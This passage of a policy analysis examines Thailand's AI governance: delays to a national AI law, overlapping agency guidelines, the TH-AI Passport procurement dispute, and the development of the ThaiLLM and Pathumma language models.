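The government also had less reason to hurry a law, because officials could manage for a time with guidelines for some uses of AI and industry rules for others. Leesa-nguansuk (2025) reports in *An intelligent approach to AI governance* that Sak Segkhoonthod, a senior ETDA adviser, said Thailand had so far relied on soft law, meaning guidelines. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, most of the innovation support in the 2025 principles needed no new legislation. The securities regulator had its own AI framework from 2023.

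Some people outside ETDA also prefer to use existing tools. In September 2026, according to PostToday, Pachara Naripthaphan argued that Thailand should apply its existing laws first and did not need to rush into strict controls. By 2025, however, Sak was arguing for a law, so a preference for guidelines does not explain why ETDA missed its July 2025 deadline.

The split probably added some months to the first delay and little to the second. The EU's timetable and the availability of softer tools better explain the delay from 2023 to 2025, and the collapse of two governments better explains the delay the year after.

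### The guidelines that came first

While the drafts stalled, agencies in both ministries wrote guidelines. ONDE published the Thailand AI Ethics Guideline in 2021. NSTDA followed with its own on 31 March 2022, drawing partly on the work of an EU expert group. UNESCO later listed separate ethics guidelines among the signs of fragmentation, although NSTDA's also drew on the principles in ONDE's text.

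NSTDA's guideline applies to the agency's staff, research partners and grant recipients, companies in its science park, and relevant subcontractors. Of its 38 provisions for researchers, 18 are compulsory, though three of these do not bind projects in early development. The rest are recommendations or best practice.

A researcher starts by classifying the project by risk. Software that screens job applications, for example, counts as high-risk because it affects employment, so the researcher must follow the relevant provisions closely. A project with unacceptable risk, such as one that threatens people's safety or basic rights, cannot go ahead. NSTDA cannot regulate the AI market, but it can set conditions for its staff, the projects it funds and its tenants. It had compulsory AI rules for them more than four years before ETDA put its bill out for comment.

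ETDA's advisory guidelines reach a wider audience. The AI Governance Center, which produces them, has operated under ETDA since 2022, according to GovInsider's *Thailand readies mandatory AI rules for public agencies*, but Tanaset says it started in 2025. The earlier date is more likely, because Tilleke & Gibbins described the center as an existing body in May 2025, when ETDA proposed to make it the regulator.

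ETDA announced the centre's new name, the AI Governance Practice Center, on 29 June 2026. In late August, the news site SpringNews (2026) still presented the upgrade as part of ETDA's plans for 2027, so the centre's work may take longer to change than its name. The centre develops guidelines and tools, monitors risks and laws, trains staff and advises organisations. ETDA wants to grow from an initial 40 trainers to reach 3,000 executives by 2027. It is also seeking UNESCO recognition for the centre by early 2028.

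Duplication is easier to see in the practical tools than in the ethical principles. ETDA offers organisations an AI Readiness Scan. In July 2026 the research policy office on the MHESI side, where Tanaset works, launched an AI readiness index with two partners, hoping to assess 5,000 organisations in a year. ONDE and NECTEC also promote a readiness tool, but it is unclear how it relates to the index. Organisations therefore have at least two official ways to assess their readiness for AI, and the results may not be comparable.

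### A rule for every state agency becomes a trial

ETDA's guideline for executives was supposed to go further. Under ETDA's general framework, as PostToday summarises it, an organisation should set up internal oversight, plan how it will use AI and manage the risks, and supervise each system from data input to the handling of data after the service closes.

In mid-2026 ETDA's head, Chaichana Mitrpant, said the guideline would become "a mandatory framework for all state agencies using AI" once approved, according to GovInsider, which was quoting the Bangkok Post. ETDA could not impose this alone, because its supervisory power covers certain businesses but not a hospital or school under another ministry.

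Tanaset reports that the DE Committee, chaired by the MDES minister, approved the guideline on 29 June and reviewed the core structure of the AI bill at the same meeting. Thairath gave the date as 30 June. But on 24 August the committee discussed the guideline again and decided on a trial. Ekniti Nitithanprapas, a deputy prime minister and the finance minister, chaired that meeting. Bangkokbiznews reported that departments, public organisations and state enterprises under MDES would try the guideline first. The committee wanted model agencies and a systematic evaluation, followed by a revised version for wider use.

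Two explanations could reconcile the decisions. Thairath's name for the board suggests that the June meeting was of one of the DE Committee's specialised committees. If so, that committee may have endorsed the guideline and sent it to the full board, which would also explain the different chairs. Alternatively, the full DE Committee may have approved the text in June and waited until August to decide who should follow it. The first explanation fits the details somewhat better. In either case, the June decision approved the guideline's content, and there is no sign that it bound every state agency.

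The committee reportedly wanted the trial to show the problems and limits of AI in real government work before it extended the guideline. That is sensible for a document that may have to suit both a tax office and a school. But the first users will be bodies under the ministry that wrote the guideline, and some of them already work on AI policy. They may find it easier to follow than a provincial hospital would, so a good result would not prove that the rest of the state is ready.

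The trial is also limited to the ministry, so it leaves out NSTDA, which has four years' experience of compulsory rules for AI projects. MDES could invite NSTDA to share what it has learned before the wider rollout. The draft AI Act would go further than the trial, since according to Tanaset it provides for ethical impact assessments and a public registry for government AI systems. Agencies outside MDES can treat the guideline as advice until such duties become law or the DE Committee extends it.

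## Two national projects: TH-AI Passport and ThaiLLM

While ETDA was drafting AI rules, other agencies were funding AI projects. TH-AI Passport is a 1.6-billion-baht MDES scheme that gives the public free access to AI models that normally require a subscription. ThaiLLM is a Thai-language model released in April 2026. The DE Fund supported both. TH-AI Passport stayed within MDES, but ThaiLLM also needed a supercomputer from the MHESI side.

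### What the public gets

Up to five million Thais aged 15 or over can register for TH-AI Passport. They use a platform called AiPASS, which offers more than 30 models from 14 developers. RYT9's *TH-AI Passport มาแรง!! ยอดลงทะเบียนล่วงหน้าทะลุ 1 ล้านราย* (2026) lists mostly foreign examples, including GPT, Claude and Gemini models, but also NECTEC's Pathumma.

People who join TH-AI Passport in the first three months get 30 days at the "Innovator" level, which has the stronger models, according to Voice TV's *ดีอี แจงโครงการ TH-AI Passport จัดเก็บข้อมูล* (2026). To keep that level, they must earn at least 100 points a month from online lessons. The platform screens each request and masks any personal data in it before sending the request to a foreign AI company. MDES says these companies may not keep the data or train their models on it.

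The MDES minister, Chaiyachonok Chidchob, justified the scheme by pointing to Thailand's low use of AI. Thairath's *Chaiyachonok Confirms TH-AI Passport 1.6 Billion Baht Project is Transparent* (2026) gives a rate of 10.7 per cent, compared with 23.5 in Vietnam and 60.9 in Singapore. He expected the scheme to raise Thailand's rate to about 23 per cent. That forecast seems to count all five million people as new users, although free premium models will also attract people who already use AI.

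MDES put the cost at about 27 baht per person a month. Thanachart Numnonda, director of the IMC Institute, pointed out that individual subscriptions cost from about 700 to nearly 10,000 baht, according to Post Today's *ดีอีเบรกจ่าย 324 ล้านพาสปอร์ต AI* (2026). He thought the planned system was no better than free AI, but would have supported one that matched the paid versions.

A bulk buyer can expect a discount, but 27 baht is about 4 per cent of the price of the cheapest subscription, so the supplier must either limit use strictly or expect most people to use very little. How much use each person gets matters as much as which models are on the list. The specification left the amount open and, according to Thairath, focused on results instead of a fixed number of tokens, the pieces of text by which AI companies measure and charge for use.

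### From the economic cabinet to a contract

The economic cabinet, which the prime minister chairs, considered the scheme on 10 November 2025, and MDES dates the project's start to 17 November. Public comment on the terms took place on 15 December, three days after Anutin dissolved parliament. The tender opened later that month and the winner was announced at the end of January 2026, so a caretaker government ran the tender. Much of this chronology comes from opposition politicians, whose account RYT9 reported in June, but it is consistent with MDES's start date.

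ONDE was the buyer, and the DE Fund provided the money. In August 2026 the minister said that the Fund held about 2 billion baht and that its existing plan was rather broad, according to RYT9's *ไชยชนก ยันเดินหน้าโครงการ TH-AI Passport* (2026). It is unclear whether the 2 billion included money already set aside for TH-AI Passport, but either way the scheme was very large relative to the Fund. A broad plan also gives the Fund's committee few grounds for refusing a project.

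### The opposition's case

In June 2026 the People's Party, which leads the opposition, called on the prime minister to cancel the scheme. Theerachat Kortrakul, of the party's digital policy team, said the terms had changed between the economic cabinet's meeting and the public comment. The registration period had fallen from 90 days to 30, and the deadline for starting the service from 120 days to 90. The new terms also added advertising screens at 6,000 points in 1,500 convenience stores. Theerachat suggested that the changes might be connected to the dissolution of parliament.

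Rukchanok Srinork, a People's Party MP, alleged that the winning company knew in advance that it would get the contract. Her evidence was a computer file dating from 27 October 2025, two weeks before the economic cabinet's meeting. She also said that the education ministry and MHESI had similar schemes, for a total of nearly 10 billion baht. The party's leader, Natthaphong, complained that the National AI Committee had not met to consider any of this.

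The claim about the terms is the easiest to check, since anyone with both documents can compare them. A ministry may have good reasons to shorten a deadline, but the advertising screens need more explanation. The date of the file is weaker evidence, because MDES says it asked companies about prices before the tender, and a company could have produced the file for that purpose. The file's contents, and whether the other bidders had the same notice, would matter more. Neither a court nor the anti-corruption commission is known to have found wrongdoing.

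If the claim about the other ministries is correct, MHESI had no say over the first purchase and was itself a second buyer of similar services. According to Natthaphong, the National AI Committee includes all three ministries, so it could have compared the schemes before anyone signed a contract.

In June, Karndee Leopairote, a deputy leader of the Democrat Party, pointed out that procurement law lets an agency amend a contract for the public benefit. By July she wanted TH-AI Passport to end, according to Prachatai's *'การดี' ย้ำโครงการ TH-AI Passport* (2026).

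### MDES changes how it pays

Chaiyachonok maintained that the procurement was lawful and competitive. The day before a public forum on 11 June, he said the terms allowed cancellation but MDES could instead negotiate an addendum, according to RYT9's *"ไชยชนก" เมิน TH-AI PASSPORT*. At the forum, the ministry's permanent secretary, Patchara Anuntasilpa, defended the price survey as normal practice, according to Spring News' *เปิดเวที TH-AI Passport Forum* (2026).

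MDES chose to amend the contract so that it would pay only for people who use the service. Officials have described the change in two ways. Post Today's *TH-AI Passport ยังไม่จบ* (2026) reports that in July ONDE's secretary-general, Wetang Phuangsup, called it a move away from a lump-sum purchase, which risked paying the full price even if few people used the service. In August, MDES said that the old contract had already tied payment to use, because the company had to deliver five million logins before it was paid, and that the amendment only made this clearer.

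Wetang's version is more convincing. According to Karndee, by June the company had delivered the work for a first instalment of 324 million baht, and the only reason MDES had not paid was that it had not yet inspected the work. That was more than two months before the public could use the system, so at least one payment apparently did not depend on logins. The amendment was probably a real concession. ONDE also sent it to the Office of the Attorney General for review.

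The new price is 24.6951 baht a month for each active user, according to RYT9's *ดีอี โชว์ยอดลงทละเบียน TH-AI Passport* (2026). An active user is someone at the Innovator level who uses the service at least once in the month and has enough study points. Five million such users would cost about 1.48 billion baht a year. If only the 1.47 million people who had registered by 3 September qualified every month, the cost would be about 436 million baht. The amendment greatly reduces the risk of paying for unused places.

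### Early results

The service opened on 31 August, seven months after the award, despite the shorter deadlines in the terms. By 3 September users had entered more than four million prompts, about three per registered person. Some 722,000 people had finished at least one lesson, and about 114,000 had earned a certificate. These numbers are respectable for the first few days, though people could register from 19 August and the most enthusiastic users may have earned most of the certificates.

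The company did not report the number of active users, on which its payment depends. Thai PBS's *เปิดใช้งาน 3 วัน "TH-AI Passport" ไม่ได้แจ้งยอด "Active user"* (2026) reports that, according to ONDE, the company gave no reason for this. ONDE will need its own way of checking the count, since the company earns more when the count is higher.

In Post Today's *“การดี” ท้า “ไชยชนก” วัดผล TH-AI Passport* (2026), Karndee dismissed the target of five million registrations as a marketing figure and asked for indicators of real results. Patchara had already conceded much of this at the June forum. He said that success meant people learning to use AI and that handing out five million places was not enough, according to Sanook's *TH-AI Passport เปิดเวทีรับฟังความเห็น* (2026).

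No later figures for users or payments have surfaced. The People's Party had threatened to complain to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, and in August Chaiyachonok said he was not worried about a complaint, according to Bangkokbiznews' *TH-AI Passport แรง! ทะลุ 3 แสน 'ไชยชนก’ ลั่นไม่ถูกใจแต่ถูกกฎหมาย* (2026). It is unclear whether anyone filed one. The Budget Bureau did not approve 900 million baht for a second phase. On launch day the minister said MDES would consider continuing the scheme after a year if it had improved people's lives.

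### Who contributed to ThaiLLM

Tanaset writes that NSTDA, MHESI, NECTEC and the DE Fund unveiled ThaiLLM on 20 April 2026. It has versions with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and its developers trained it on more than 100 billion tokens. Finance, technology and health care organisations are testing it, and programmers can connect to it with tools made for OpenAI's models.

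Developers who train models of this size from scratch now typically use trillions of tokens, so ThaiLLM's makers probably took an existing open model and trained it further in Thai. That is a sensible way to save money, but it would mean the national model is built partly on someone else's work.

NSTDA's contribution to ThaiLLM is the clearest. The model runs entirely on LANTA, the supercomputer at NSTDA's computing centre, ThaiSC. NECTEC says it developed the model, according to Post Today. The DE Fund presumably provided money. Its 80-million-baht grant for a language-model project on LANTA may well have been for ThaiLLM. That grant was a twentieth the size of the TH-AI Passport budget.

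BDI's role is harder to establish. Tanaset does not mention BDI, but RYT9 named it alongside ThaiLLM when reporting the People's Party's proposal to spend the TH-AI Passport money on Thai AI instead. Tanaset's office is on the MHESI side and NECTEC was describing its own work, so both accounts may understate what BDI, an MDES agency, did. BDI's work with large data sets would have suited it to coordinating the project or supplying training text, but it is unclear whether it did either.

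### Whether Pathumma duplicates ThaiLLM

NECTEC also has Pathumma, which it launched in 2024, according to NSTDA. Post Today, however, reports that NECTEC developed ThaiLLM first and then built Pathumma on it. Both accounts could be true if NECTEC rebuilt later versions of Pathumma on ThaiLLM, or if work on ThaiLLM began long before its public launch.

ThaiLLM serves mainly as a general model that companies and agencies can build on. NECTEC has turned Pathumma, which is not limited to text, into office tools: one answers questions from an agency's documents, another drafts terms of reference and agreements, and a third summarises meetings. A newer platform, Pathumma Connect, can check whether someone is entitled to a service, fill in the form and track its progress.

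Pathumma and ThaiLLM may duplicate each other in the underlying Thai text model. If Pathumma now uses ThaiLLM, the state has paid for one base model and a set of services built on it, but if NECTEC maintains a separate text model, the state is paying for similar work twice. NECTEC could resolve this question by publishing which base model each version of Pathumma uses. Some overlap is likely, but the services serve a distinct enough purpose to justify keeping Pathumma.

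Data from TH-AI Passport could help develop both ThaiLLM and Pathumma. Thairath's *Chaiyachonok Confirms TH-AI Passport Budget Based on Actual Usage* (2026) reports that when Chaiyachonok was asked on launch day about unstable Thai output, he said non-personal data from the scheme would speed up development of a Thai language model. He did not name the model. If he meant ThaiLLM or Pathumma, ONDE would have to agree with NECTEC on how to share the data.

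### Data that agencies keep to themselves

Such agreements are difficult in Thailand. In March 2026, NXPO (MHESI's policy office) and the Tech for Good Institute, a non-profit research body, held a roundtable on new technologies with speakers from depa, BDI, TDRI, a university and a trade association. Participants said that agencies kept important data sets separate, which made it harder to base policy on evidence and to show investors where the opportunities were. Limited data sharing also made regulatory sandboxes less effective. The institute's press release, *Governing Frontier Technologies in Thailand* (2026), summarises the discussion without saying who made which point, and it reflects informed opinion more than measurement.

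Pitaksantayothin (2024) helps to explain the problem, finding in *Harnessing Data for Democratic Development in South and Southeast Asia* that open-data rules and privacy rules could apply to the same data set, depending on the agency and the context. Officials have wide discretion to withhold information, and about 90 per cent of public data sets are available only on request. An official who is unsure which rule applies has good reason to refuse a request from any ministry, and merging NECTEC with an MDES agency would not remove that uncertainty.

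NECTEC's tools partly avoid the problem, because an agency can install Pathumma on its own system and keep its documents there. This works well for a chatbot that answers questions about one department's services, but it doesn't help a researcher who needs to combine tax, health and education data.

The roundtable participants also defined digital sovereignty as the ability to govern technology, which does not require owning all of it. They recommended setting terms with foreign providers and avoiding dependence on any one of them. On that view, it is reasonable in principle for TH-AI Passport to buy from 14 developers and restrict what they do with the data, and the objections to the project are mainly about procurement and value for money.

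### Who could have stopped each project

| | TH-AI Passport | ThaiLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Started by | MDES, through ONDE | Unclear; NECTEC says it developed the model |
| Paid for by | DE Fund | DE Fund, probably in part; NSTDA provided computing |
| Known reviews | Economic cabinet; public comment and forum; Attorney General's office, for the amendment | None reported |
| Could have stopped it | Prime minister, MDES minister, DE Fund committee, or ONDE under the contract | DE Fund committee or NSTDA, by withholding support |

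MHESI had no direct way to stop TH-AI Passport. Its minister could have argued in the DE Committee that the scheme departed from the digital plan, but a scheme to spread AI skills would fit almost any such plan. The National AI Committee could have raised the overlap with other ministries' schemes, but it lacked a clear legal basis and probably could not have blocked the contract. Public criticism from politicians and experts led to the main changes, after ONDE had signed the contract.

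Other members of the DE Fund's committee can outvote the Budget Bureau. The Bureau had more control over the second phase, and the 900 million baht for that phase was not approved. Paying for the first phase from the Fund therefore avoided a check that the ordinary budget would have provided.

ThaiLLM depended on both the Fund's support and LANTA. If the Fund had not supported the project, NSTDA could have used its own research money, though probably for a smaller model. Without LANTA, the developers would have had to rent computing power elsewhere.
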